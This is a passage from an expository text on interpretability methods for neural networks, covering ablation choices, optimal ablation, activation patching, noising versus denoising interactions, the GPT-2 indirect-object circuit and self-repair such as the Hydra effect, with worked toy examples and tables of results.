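To minimize spoofing, Li and Janson first require the replacement R to be statistically independent of the input X, so that it carries no information about the particular input. They call such methods total ablations. Zero and the mean qualify because they are constants, and resample ablation qualifies because the second input is chosen independently of the first. Added noise and counterfactual ablation are only partial ablations, since R still depends on x.

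Among the total ablations, they propose the constant with the smallest gap, which they call optimal ablation:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[ L( M(X, a), M(X) ) ]

No total ablation has a smaller gap than this one, even if it draws its replacements at random. The proof is short:

1. For any constant a, write g(a) for its gap, E[ L( M(X, a), M(X) ) ].
2. Now take a total ablation with a random replacement R. Because R is independent of X, the inputs have the same distribution whatever value R takes. Over the runs in which R = a, the average loss is therefore g(a).
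3. The gap over all runs is the average of these values, E[ g(R) ].
4. By definition, g(a*) is the smallest value of g. An average of numbers that are all at least g(a*) is itself at least g(a*).

For example, suppose the three-unit network uses squared error as its loss and h1 is held at a constant a between 0 and 1. On x = 0 the output is a instead of 0, an error of a². On x = 1 the output is still 1. So g(a) = a²/2, which is smallest at a = 0. Setting h1 to its mean gives g(0.5) = 0.125. Resampling sets h1 to 0 half the time and 1 half the time, so its gap is the average of g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 0.5, or 0.25.

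For h3, the error comes from x = 1, where the output is a instead of 1, so g(a) = (1 − a)²/2 and the best constant is 1.

| Replacement | Mean squared error, h1 | Mean squared error, h3 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mean | 0.125 | 0 |
| Resample | 0.25 | 0 |
| Optimal constant | 0 | 0 |

Even in a network this small, neither zero nor the mean is the best constant for both units. Zero is best for h1 but bad for h3, for which the mean is best.

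The proof requires the replacement to be independent of the input, so it does not cover counterfactual ablation. With only two inputs, the natural counterfactual for x is 1 − x. Replacing h1's activation on x with its activation on 1 − x gives the wrong output for x = 0 and the right one for x = 1, so the mean squared error is 0.5. That is twice the resample gap, even though x can be determined exactly from the replacement. A counterfactual gap can also be smaller than the optimal gap, and it is always zero in the extreme case where π(x) = x.

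Replacing both h1 and h2 with constants makes the output the same on every input. Even the best constants, which give an output of 0.5, leave a mean squared error of 0.25.

No formula gives a* in a real network, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by stochastic gradient descent, keeping the network's weights fixed. This search may not find the best constant, so the gap they report is, apart from sampling error, an upper bound on the minimum gap.

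### Six ablations of the same heads

Li and Janson used six of these methods to ablate each of the 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks of GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. For each method, the table gives the average gap, the optimal gap as a share of its gap for the median component, and how closely its ranking of the components matches the counterfactual ranking.

| Ablation | Average gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median) | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
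|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, replacing zero with a better constant removes almost nine tenths of the damage from ablation. The better constant contains no more information about the input than zero does, so Li and Janson attribute the whole difference to spoofing. On this account, two thirds of a typical mean-ablation gap and more than four fifths of a typical resample gap are unrelated to what the component contributes.

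The correlation of 0.590 shows that the methods differ in more than scale. Zero ablation puts the heads in a substantially different order from counterfactual ablation, so a researcher who picked the top ten could end up studying different heads depending on the method.

The correlation of 0.907 is weaker evidence than it looks, because counterfactual ablation is itself one more choice of replacement and nobody knows the true importance of these heads. Li and Janson compare against it because they consider it the best of the earlier methods where a good π exists. The two methods also disagree about size. The average optimal gap is about 12% of the average counterfactual gap, even though the median share is 88.9%. Some components must therefore have counterfactual gaps many times larger than their optimal gaps, and these are probably among the components researchers would most want to study.

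### Is the smallest gap the right one?

The optimal gap indicates how well the network could do, at best, without any information from a component, so it is the right quantity for deciding what to prune. The optimal gap for h1 is 0 because the network can manage without h1 as long as h2 is there, but the resample gap of 0.25 shows that changing h1 sometimes changes the output. Anyone tracing which units influence the output would therefore miss h1 if they looked only at the optimal gap.

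Li and Janson acknowledge that they have no exact definition of importance. They describe it as a summary of many causal effects, and accept that there may be no rigorous way to prove one summary correct. Their proof shows that the optimal constant gives the minimum, but leaves open whether the minimum is the right quantity to measure.

The constant also comes from a search on the task, so it can carry information about the task, though not about the individual prompt. For instance, it might hold a component at a value that suits sentences about two people and a gift. This is a minor concern with a single component, but when a researcher ablates most of the network at once, thousands of fitted constants could together perform part of the task. Li and Janson limit this risk by fitting one constant per component instead of one for every connection between components.

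They also concede that a well-chosen constant may activate mechanisms that the network had not been using. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks because spare mechanisms would waste capacity. The spare units in Mozer and Smolensky's networks and the backup heads in real transformers are evidence against that argument.

Even the best constant does not remove all of the spoofing. If a component always carries definite information about the input, no value means "unknown", and any constant will be misleading on some inputs.

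A variant of the method can test whether a component only sorts inputs into k classes. If it does, k constants should be enough to reproduce the intact output, using whichever constant works best for each input. If we treat h1 and h2 as one component, a single pair of constants gives an error of at least 0.25, as above, but two pairs, (0, 0) and (1, 1), reduce it to zero. This fits the fact that the two units together carry exactly one binary distinction.

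### Drawing with or without regard to the other units

Resample ablation ignores what the rest of the network is doing. It draws from the component's marginal distribution, meaning the values it takes over all inputs. To avoid clashes, one could draw from the conditional distribution instead, meaning the values it takes when the other units have their current activations:

marginal: R ~ P(h1)
conditional: R ~ P(h1 | h2, h3)

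In the three-unit network, conditional sampling never changes the output. Because h1 always equals h2, the draw for h1 returns the value it already had. The draws for h2 and h3 also return their existing values, so every unit gets a score of zero. Li and Janson observe that real networks are similar, since the other neurons in a layer usually determine a neuron's value almost exactly. Conditional sampling would then barely change that value, so it would hardly be an intervention.

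The choice first caused trouble in work on input features, where it is possible to draw plausible values for a missing pixel or a missing entry in a form. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for marginal draws there too. They consider the function

f(x1, x2) = x1

with two inputs that are always equal, and are 0 or 1 with equal chance. By construction, x2 is irrelevant. Suppose both inputs are 1. Before either is known, the expected output is 1/2. Now fix x2 = 1 and draw x1 conditionally. It has to be 1 as well, so the expected output rises to 1, and x2 gets the credit for an increase of 1/2. If x1 is known first, x2 adds nothing. The average over the two orders is known as the Shapley value, and it gives x2 a score of 1/4. With marginal draws, x1 is still 0 or 1 with equal chance after x2 is fixed, the expected output stays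 at 1/2, and x2 scores zero.

Conditional draws also produce the opposite error in this example. If we remove only x1 and redraw it given x2, we get the same value back, so the only input the function uses appears to have no effect.

The mistake, in Janzing and colleagues' view, is to confuse observing a value with setting it. Setting x2 leaves the distribution of x1 as it was:

E[ f | do(X2 = x2) ] = E[ f(X1, x2) ], with X1 drawn from its marginal distribution

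In simulations with linear functions, marginal draws also recovered each input's contribution more accurately than conditional draws. These simulations add little, because the correct contribution was defined as a weight times the input's distance from its mean, which is what marginal draws give for a linear function. The example and the causal argument support marginal draws more strongly. Conditional draws are still the right way to predict the output from x2 alone, but that is a different aim from finding out which inputs the function uses.

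### Sweeping a unit over its range

A single replacement shows the effect of one value. A researcher can also set a unit to many values in turn and plot the average output against them, much as a pharmacologist plots response against dose. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, define the average causal effect of setting xᵢ to α as

ACE(α) = E[ y | do(xᵢ = α) ] − baseline

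Their baseline is the mean of E[ y | do(xᵢ = α) ] with α distributed uniformly over its whole range. They choose a uniform distribution because they assume no knowledge of how someone would set α, and they allow a different one where such knowledge exists. A later paper, *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (2023), measures the effect against one chosen baseline value instead.

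Chattopadhyay and colleagues vary a network's inputs across a range of values, although the same definition works for a hidden unit. Running the whole dataset for each value of α would be slow, so they approximate the average output from the means and covariances of the inputs, then fit a polynomial to the results. They tried this on a network that sorts irises into three species by petal and sepal size. Small petals favoured one species, medium petals another and large petals the third. A test with only the smallest and largest values could easily miss how the network identifies the species with medium petals.

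In another test, they trained a network to classify long sequences in which only the first three entries determined the label. In the sweep, the third entry had no effect, which looked like an error. To check, they replaced each entry with random noise over a million sequences. This changed 1,956 predictions for the first entry, 9 for the second, and none for the third. The network had learned to classify the sequences without using the third entry. A popular method that averages slopes along a line from a baseline to the input had given that entry a positive score.

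Sweeping a unit through a range of values avoids the choice of a single replacement, but the range must still be chosen. In the three-unit network, setting h1 to α gives an output of α on x = 0 and 1 on x = 1, for an average of (1 + α)/2. Setting h3 to α gives an average of α/2. Both averages rise by 1/2 as α goes from 0 to 1, so the two units matter equally on this measure. But if the sweep covers only values that a unit takes on real inputs, h3 has just one value, and there is no curve to measure.

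Averaging over inputs can also conceal an effect. The line for h1 averages a slope of 1 on x = 0 and a slope of 0 on x = 1. The effect disappears completely when y = a · b and b is 1 or −1 with equal chance. The average output is then 0 for every value of a, although changing a always changes y. Geiger and colleagues warn in their work on the adding network that average effects leave out part of the causal structure. It is safer to plot separate curves for different groups of inputs before averaging them.

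Recent curves from a language model suggest that straight lines are a poor assumption there too. Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, studied how Llama 3.2, a model from Meta with 3 billion parameters, translates English words into French. Their "neurons" are the individual numbers in the attention heads' outputs at the last token. For each one they computed d, the difference between its mean activation on prompts with ten worked examples and its mean on prompts with none. They then added a multiple of this difference to the activation on prompts without examples:

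R = h(x) + s · d

At s = 0 the network is unchanged, and at s = 1 the neuron's activation has shifted by the average amount that the examples would have shifted it. The formula includes the original activation, so the intervention adjusts that value rather than fixing it or replacing it entirely. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) call such operations interventionals, rules that turn a component's old mechanism into a new one.

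Ernst and colleagues used slopes to estimate which neurons would raise the logit of the correct French word the most, an approach similar to Mozer and Smolensky's shortcut, and then varied s for a random selection of the top 16. The logit did not change linearly with s, and for some of these neurons it fell, although the estimate had predicted a rise. These curves cover one task and a handful of neurons in one model. They also track the logit of a single word, which can rise simply because all the logits rise, so the team switched to a loss that takes every token into account when searching for the best strengths.

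That search repeatedly adjusts which neurons to change and their strengths. Across 12 tasks and three models, changing between 1 and 64 neurons was typically enough to make a model perform the task without examples. The strengths had to be chosen together: when Ernst and colleagues varied the strengths of pairs of neurons from different layers, the two neurons affected each other's results, and the logit peaked at a different strength for each.

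## Swapping activations between two inputs

Counterfactual ablation inserts a component's activation on one input into a run on a closely matched input. Researchers can also swap in the opposite direction. Activation patching covers both directions and has become the standard way to find the parts of a language model that produce a given behaviour.

Patching starts from a pair of inputs. The network shows the behaviour on the clean input, and the corrupted input changes the property under study. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompts "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome", and "The Louvre is in", which it should complete with "Paris". To test one component, such as an attention head:

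1. Run the network on the clean input, saving the component's activation and the output.
2. Run it on the corrupted input and save the same two things.
3. Run it on the corrupted input again, but overwrite the component's activation with the clean one and let everything downstream recompute.
4. Measure how far the output has moved back towards the clean output.
5. Repeat for every component and for many pairs, then average.

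This version is called denoising because it puts a clean activation into a corrupted run. In the reverse version, noising, the researcher runs the clean input in step 3, inserts the corrupted activation, and measures how far the output moves from the clean output.

To make results comparable across tasks, Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, divide by the gap between the two unpatched runs:

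normalised effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 on the clean prompt, −3.5 on the corrupted prompt, and 0 after patching. The normalised effect is then 3.5/7 = 0.5, so the patch restored half of the behaviour. Averaging the numerator and denominator separately over all pairs before dividing is safer, because a single pair whose two outputs nearly agree has a denominator close to zero and can dominate an average of the per-pair ratios.

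### What a pair of inputs can reveal

Patching only finds components that handle the difference between the two inputs. Swapping activations between the Colosseum and Louvre prompts locates the components that process the landmark. If the second prompt is the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro", patching locates those that process the language. A component that does the same thing on both prompts, like h3 in the three-unit network, scores zero even if it is essential.

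The indirect-object task allows many different pairs. For the clean sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", these are some of the options, adapted from a list by Heimersheim and Nanda:

| Names in the corrupted sentence | What patching traces |
|---|---|
| Mary and John … John | The right name and its position |
| John and Mary … John | The right name but not its position |
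| Alice and Bob … Alice | Where the model represents the names |
| Mary and John … Alice | Whether any name occurs twice |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | Anything that depends on the names or their repetition |

They recommend small changes for exploring a model, since these narrow down what each component represents. To confirm a finished explanation, they recommend changing everything it mentions.

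### Gender bias and the aspirin problem

The reasoning behind patching comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that separates the routes by which a cause produces its effect. Suppose a drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, and the aspirin also affects their illness. The drug then has a direct effect on the illness and an indirect effect through the aspirin. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied this analysis to language models, treating the input as the drug and a neuron or attention head as the aspirin. Mueller and colleagues credit the paper with popularising causal methods in interpretability.

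Vig and his co-workers studied gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was 13.1. They defined three effects, each as a proportional change from the ratio for "nurse":

- The total effect comes from changing "nurse" to "man". Here it is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93.
- The direct effect comes from changing the word while holding the component at its activation for "nurse".
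- The indirect effect comes from keeping "nurse" but giving the component its activation for "man".

All three effects are easy to compute in a network because a researcher can run the same sentence under any intervention, whereas nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

Across 2,873 prompts about professions, the average total effect was 112.3 in GPT-2 small and 0.12 in a copy with random weights, so the bias comes from training. To study attention heads, Vig and colleagues used longer sentences whose meaning depends on who "she" or "he" refers to. Patching the attention weights of 10 heads had as much effect as patching all 144. The heads seemed to work independently, since their separate effects added up to within about 11% of the effect of patching them all together.

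Patching the neurons in GPT-2 small one at a time produced effects that added up to 4.0, but patching them all at once had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues concluded that neurons amplify one another.

The choice of measure could explain much of this gap. A ratio of probabilities multiplies contributions that add in the logits. If many small contributions raised the logit difference by a total of 4, the ratio would grow about 55-fold, even if no neuron affected any other. This rough calculation ignores the averaging over prompts, but it suggests that interaction between components is better measured in logits.

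### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known use of patching is the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. They proposed that the model finds the names in the sentence, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. Their circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, divided into seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Role in "Mary and John … Mary gave the apple to" |
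|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "Mary" to the next token |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "Mary", attend to the first and signal a repeat |
| Induction | 4 | Produce the same signal using the previous token heads' output |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Carry the signal to the last token and steer the name movers away from "Mary" |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "John" and copy it to the output |
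| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Mostly take over when the name movers are gone |

Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output. Ordinary patching changes a head's contribution to everything after it, so it cannot separate a head that affects the output directly from one that acts through other heads. They therefore introduced path patching, which changes a head's output only along chosen routes. They first looked for heads that directly affected the logits, and found the name movers. Then they looked for heads that affected where the name movers attended, and continued back towards the input. The replacement activations came from sentences with three random names.

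They also tested each role separately. For each name mover head, they passed the representation of a name through the head's weights and checked which tokens the output promoted. The same name was among the top five more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head.

Another test showed that the early heads mainly send forward the position of the repeated name rather than the name. Patching the duplicate token and induction heads with activations that indicated a different position did at least 88% as much damage as patching the S-inhibition heads. Changing the name but keeping its position did less than 8% as much damage.

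If the model finds the answer by discarding a repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned the right name again, such as "John had a good day". The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of the giver had no such effect. The success of this prediction is good evidence for the proposed algorithm, although Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of the trick without knowing the circuit.

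The account barely covers the MLP blocks. The model could still do the task after the removal of any single block except the first, but it failed when all the blocks after the first were removed.

Several heads in the circuit appeared to do the same job, so Wang and colleagues checked whether they had missed any. They ablated all three name movers at once, expecting the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. With the name movers still ablated, they repeated path patching and found that other heads were now writing the name to the output. They called the eight with the largest effects backup name movers, though only four of these closely resemble the originals.

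This is a case of self-repair, in which later components offset an ablation. Wang and colleagues suspect that it results from dropout during training.

### Trying out the choices on a known circuit

Once the circuit was known, researchers could use it to compare ways of patching. Zhang and Nanda did this in 2023, when papers used widely different corrupted inputs and measures. They denoised one head at a time and counted a head as found if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean effect across heads.

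When the repeated name was corrupted, turning "Mary and John … Mary" into "Mary and John … John", patching found only one of the three name movers, the heads that write the answer. When the two names at the start were corrupted instead, almost every variant of the method found all three.

They also compared swapping names with adding random noise to a name's token vector, as in causal tracing. Noise requires no second sentence, but it seems to damage the mechanism as well as remove information. On clean prompts, the name movers gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.58. Swapping names preserved this pattern with the names' roles reversed, while noise split the weight between them, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the S-inhibition heads then recovered the full logit difference after a swap, but only about half of it after noise. Noise also made a duplicate token head look harmful,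 although earlier evidence showed that the head helped.

Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, but they recommend swapping tokens wherever a suitable pair exists. They tested only denoising, on models with at most 6 billion parameters.

Their comparison of measures gives another reason to prefer the logit difference to probability. After the second name was swapped, the model gave the original answer a probability of only 0.03. A harmful head can lower this only to zero, so its effect can't go below −0.03. The cutoff for detecting a head was −0.027, so they missed one of the two negative name movers, which scored −0.022. With three random names, the probability was only 0.0005, and they missed both. Using the logit difference, which has no floor, they found both heads with either kind of pair.

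### Why noising and denoising disagree

Noising and denoising measure different things, as the three-unit network shows. Here x = 1 is the clean input and x = 0 is the corrupted one.

Denoising h1 (setting it to 1 on x = 0) changes the output from 0 to 1, so the effect is 1 and h1 seems to account for the whole behaviour. Noising h1 (setting it to 0 on x = 1) leaves the output at 1, so the effect is 0 and h1 seems irrelevant.

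Heimersheim and Nanda had already explained such cases by comparing circuits to logic gates. When either of two components is enough, as with h1 and h2, denoising finds both and noising finds neither. When both are necessary, the reverse happens. They describe a hypothetical model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using a head that copies "Nobel" to the next position and a neuron that recognises the two words together. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, restoring the head does not recover the behaviour because "Peace" is still missing, but noising the head breaks it. Restoring the neuron alone is enough because its clean activation already reflects all its inputs.

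Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derive the exact difference between the two measurements. Let Y(r, m) be the output score when the component has its activation from input m and the rest of the network runs on input r, with 1 for clean and 0 for corrupted. There are four possible runs. For h1, they give:

| Run | Rest of the network | h1 | Output |
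|---|---|---|---|
| Y(1, 1) | clean | clean | 1 |
| Y(1, 0) | clean | corrupted | 1 |
| Y(0, 1) | corrupted | clean | 1 |
| Y(0, 0) | corrupted | corrupted | 0 |

Denoising measures what they call the pure indirect effect, or PIE, and noising measures the natural indirect effect, or NIE:

PIE = Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)
NIE = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0)

The difference between them is the interaction, INT:

INT = NIE − PIE = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1) − Y(1, 0) + Y(0, 0)

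So NIE = PIE + INT, which means that noising measures the component's effect in a corrupted network plus the change in that effect when the network is clean. For h1 the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, because in a clean run h2 already supplies everything h1 could add. If h3 copied x instead of always being 1, its effect would be 0 under denoising and 1 under noising, so the interaction would be +1.

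Statisticians do not agree on the names of these effects, which can cause confusion. Vig and colleagues call their indirect effect "natural", but they keep the original sentence and change only the component. With "nurse" as the baseline, this is the pure indirect effect (PIE).

The residual stream makes transformers especially prone to interaction. Patching a head changes what that head adds to the stream, but the rest of the stream still carries information from the original input, and later layers process the sum. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call everything that goes around the component its bypass.

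### Distance and curvature

The interaction is not always large, and there is a formula for when it must be small. Between the corrupted and the clean input, suppose the component's output changes by the vector δ_M and its bypass by δ_B. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Let g(s, t) be the output score when the component has moved a fraction s of the way from corrupted to clean, and the bypass a fraction t. The four runs are the corners of this square.
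2. PIE is the change in g as s goes from 0 to 1 while t = 0. NIE is the same change while t = 1.
3. The interaction is therefore the amount by which moving the bypass changes the effect of moving the component. Calculus expresses this as a second derivative of g, once in s and once in t, averaged over the square.
4. That derivative cannot exceed the length of δ_M times the length of δ_B times the curvature of the score.

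This gives the bound

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · C

where C is the greatest curvature of the score, as a function of the residual stream, in the region between the four runs. If the score follows a straight line there, C is zero and so is the interaction.

For example, let the stream be a single number z and the score be z². Suppose z is 0 on the corrupted input, and on the clean input the component adds 2 and the bypass adds 3. The interaction is 25 − 4 − 9 + 0 = 12. The second derivative of z² is 2 everywhere, so the bound is 2 · 3 · 2 = 12, which equals the interaction.

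The bound requires a smooth function. The operations in GPT-2 are smooth, but the cap in the three-unit network has a corner, so the bound does not apply to h1, although the definition of INT still does. C would be very hard to calculate in a large model, so the bound is more useful for explaining why an interaction is small than for predicting its size. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues moved the activations of six heads gradually from clean to corrupted, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance, which is consistent with the formula.

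They then ranked all 144 heads of GPT-2 small by each measure and computed the rank correlation between the two lists:

| Task and change of input | Rank correlation of NIE and PIE |
|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement, singular and plural exchanged | 0.996 |
| Indirect object, names swapped | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | 0.603 |
| Greater-Than, year changed to end in 01 | 0.513 |
| Indirect object, three random names | 0.509 |

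The agreement could be much lower in larger models, falling to 0.15 for the indirect-object task with random names in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for Greater-Than in GPT-2 XL.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the pattern to how similar the two prompts are. This fits the comparison between swapped and random names, but similarity in the text does not reliably predict the correlation. The Greater-Than prompts differ by only two digits and still give one of the lowest correlations. The bound concerns distances between activations, and a small edit to the text can make those distances large. A rank correlation also weights the order of nearly irrelevant heads as heavily as the order of important ones, so a low value does not by itself show that researchers would pick the wrong heads.

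The same reasoning may explain why Vig and colleagues found that the direct and indirect effects of attention heads added up to roughly the total effect. The effects add up this way only if the interaction is close to zero, and in those experiments the two inputs differed by a single pronoun.

### Heads that change places

In the indirect-object circuit, the most important heads do change places. These are the averages for six of them over 1,000 pairs with random names, in units of logit difference:

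| Head | Class | PIE (denoising) | NIE (noising) | INT | Rank by PIE, then NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | +2.575 | +0.294 | −2.281 | 1, 12 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | +1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 | 2, 142 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | +1.214 | +1.236 | 133, 1 |
| L5H5 | Induction | +0.020 | +1.082 | +1.062 | 19, 2 |
| L3H0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 | +0.544 | +0.544 | 63, 5 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | −1.249 | +0.365 | 144, 144 |

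L9H9 (head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero) has the largest effect of any head under denoising, but its effect is almost nine tenths smaller under noising, which patches a clean run. The effect of L9H6, a name mover, changes sign between the two methods, so a researcher who used only noising would conclude that this head makes the model worse at the task.

The heads that detect the repeated name show the opposite pattern. The duplicate token, induction and previous token heads have almost no effect under denoising, and eight of the nine fall outside the top 26. Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain that a corrupted prompt with three random names contains no repetition for these heads to detect. The corrupted prompt also lacks "Mary" and "John", so even if a patch restores the signal about which name to avoid, the name movers can copy only the wrong names, and the difference between the logits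 of "John" and "Mary" barely changes. Patching L9H9 avoids this problem because its clean output already contains "John".

For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the PIE across pairs was larger than the average. The averages over 1,000 pairs are still fairly precise, but averages over a handful of prompts could easily give a different ranking.

### Effects that do not add up

Patching one head at a time also fails to predict what happens when researchers patch several. For two components A and B, the noising effects combine as

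effect of A and B together = NIE(A) + NIE(B) + xINT(A, B)

where xINT is the cross-interaction between them. Noising h1 or h2 alone has no effect in the three-unit network, but noising both changes the output from 1 to 0, so their cross-interaction is +1. The sign is the reverse of the one for INT. Here a positive value means that each component matters more once the other is gone.

A larger set has a term for every pair, every triple and so on. The 26 heads of the circuit have about 67 million such terms, which is too many to measure.

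The pairs that Vaidyanathan and colleagues did measure show that a head's INT is not enough to tell which other heads it interacts with. The four backup heads that resemble name movers all have a negative INT, which suggests that they duplicate the name movers' work, but ablating the name movers barely changed the effects of three of them. Other backup heads responded much more. The effect of L10H2 rose from +0.05 to +0.31, and L11H2, which normally hurts performance by 0.36, began to help by 0.24.

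The negative name movers depend on other heads too. Ablating one of them, L10H7, normally improves the score by 1.25, but worsens it by 0.27 once the name movers are gone. This may partly explain why noising a single name mover does so little damage, since the noise could also weaken the heads that oppose that name mover.

Cross-interactions occur between MLP blocks as well as between attention heads. On the Greater-Than task, ablating one early MLP block lowered the score by 0.374, and ablating the next lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects, so testing the blocks separately understates their combined effect.

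Replacing the activations of the circuit's 26 heads with those from random-name prompts lowered the logit difference by 4.75. Surprisingly, replacing the activations of all 144 heads, including those 26, lowered it by only 3.68. Replacing all the heads had a smaller effect than replacing just the circuit's heads in 860 of the 1,000 pairs.

The other 118 heads explain this, because their effect depends on whether the circuit is intact. Ablating them lowers the score by 1.44 when it is, so they help, but raises the score by 1.08 when the circuit is already ablated, so in that case they must have been pushing the model towards the wrong name. If the starting score was near the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured, ablating every head leaves the model roughly neutral between the two names, while ablating only the circuit leaves it preferring the wrong one. The wrong name occurs twice in the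 prompt, so the model may prefer it because some of the remaining heads promote any name that appears there.

### Should researchers remove the interaction?

Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue against using only denoising, although this would avoid the interaction term because the PIE does not include it. Ranking heads by PIE would leave out nearly all the heads that detect the repeated name, and the name movers cannot pick the right answer without them. The effect of the detecting heads inherently depends on other heads, so removing the interaction term removes the evidence of what they do.

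They compare this with epidemiology, where researchers study interactions in their own right. In one study, drinking alcohol appeared to raise the risk of infection with the stomach bacterium *H. pylori* for younger people and lower it for older people. A single average effect of alcohol would hide this difference.

Choosing a pair of prompts that keeps the interaction small has a similar drawback. With swapped names, noising and denoising nearly agree, but noising ranks none of the four induction heads in the top 26, even though it ranks one of them, L5H5, second with random names. The token swaps that Zhang and Nanda recommend keep activations close to those the model normally produces, but patching can still miss part of the mechanism when noising and denoising agree.

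This is a good case for reporting both measures. The clean and corrupted runs are the same for every component, so reporting both takes one more patched run per component and pair. It is less clear how much we can learn from the interaction about an unfamiliar model. In GPT-2 small, its sign and size matched the heads' roles fairly well, but Wang and colleagues had already established those roles by ablating groups of heads. The induction heads and the negative name movers both have a positive INT, even though one class helps performance and the other harms it.

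Researchers often check circuit-finding methods on small transformers compiled from hand-written programs, because the right answer is known. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 of these models and found that in 99 of them the interaction was practically zero for every component they patched, so such artificial test cases will not settle the question.

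## Perturbing many units at once

Ablating a single component leaves all the others in place, and they can compensate for its loss, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 small. If this is common, ablating components one at a time will miss many that a model normally relies on. Varying which other components are also ablated addresses this problem.

### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They ablated one whole attention or MLP layer at a time at the last token, replacing its output with its outputs on 15 other prompts. Their measure m was the logit of the token the intact model ranked first, minus the average logit over the vocabulary.

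They compared two quantities for each layer. The total effect is the change in m when the layer's output A becomes ã and everything later recomputes. The direct effect is the change when A becomes ã but all later layers keep the outputs they had in the intact run:

total effect = m(x | do(A = ã)) − m(x)
direct effect = m(x | do(A = ã, later layers = their intact outputs)) − m(x)

An ordinary ablation measures the total effect. The direct effect covers only what the layer itself adds to the residual stream in favour of that token. (Vig and colleagues also wrote of a direct effect, but theirs belonged to the input word and bypassed the component.)

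McGrath and colleagues found that in most layers the total effect of an ablation was smaller than the layer's direct effect, even though an ablation also deprives later layers of the missing layer's output. To find out what was compensating, they recorded every layer's direct contribution before and after each ablation and added up the changes in the later layers. In one example, ablating the attention layer at depth 18 made the attention layer at depth 20 contribute much more than before. They called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off, though they acknowledge that sometimes only one component compensates.

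The late MLP layers were a second source of compensation. They normally lower the logit of the leading token, and they lowered it less when the attention layer promoting that token was ablated. This effect accounted for more of the compensation when the ablated layer was deeper, and for almost all of it by layer 23 of 32. At that layer, the size of the ablated layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in compensation across prompts.

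In the middle of the network, the two sources together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Ablating a layer that directly adds 2 to the logit would therefore lower the logit by only about 0.6.

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout during training produces backup heads. This model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself may occasionally break a component, which would favour networks that still work when one fails.

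A toy model of theirs shows why it helps to remove several things together. Let the output be y = x + f, where x normally equals the input u and f is a later component:

- Under erasure, f = −x, so y is always 0.
- Under self-repair, f = 0 as long as x = u, and f = u otherwise, so y is always u.

Setting x to 0 leaves y unchanged under both erasure and self-repair. If we also set f to 0, y stays at 0 under erasure but falls from u to 0 under self-repair.

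### What does the repairing

Whole layers are blunt targets, and factual prompts are a narrow test. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore ablated individual attention heads on ordinary text, using a million tokens of training data for most of their models. They defined

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

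If a head directly contributes 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2 when it is ablated, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads in several model families, hoping for cleaner results than ablating layers gives, but the results were not cleaner. For many heads in the later layers, the model compensated for the ablation on the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most. This self-repair was rarely complete and varied enormously from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

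Some of the repair came from an operation that interpretability researchers often ignore. Before converting the residual stream into logits, the model divides it by a number S proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the divisor drops to a smaller value S′ and everything still in the stream counts for more:

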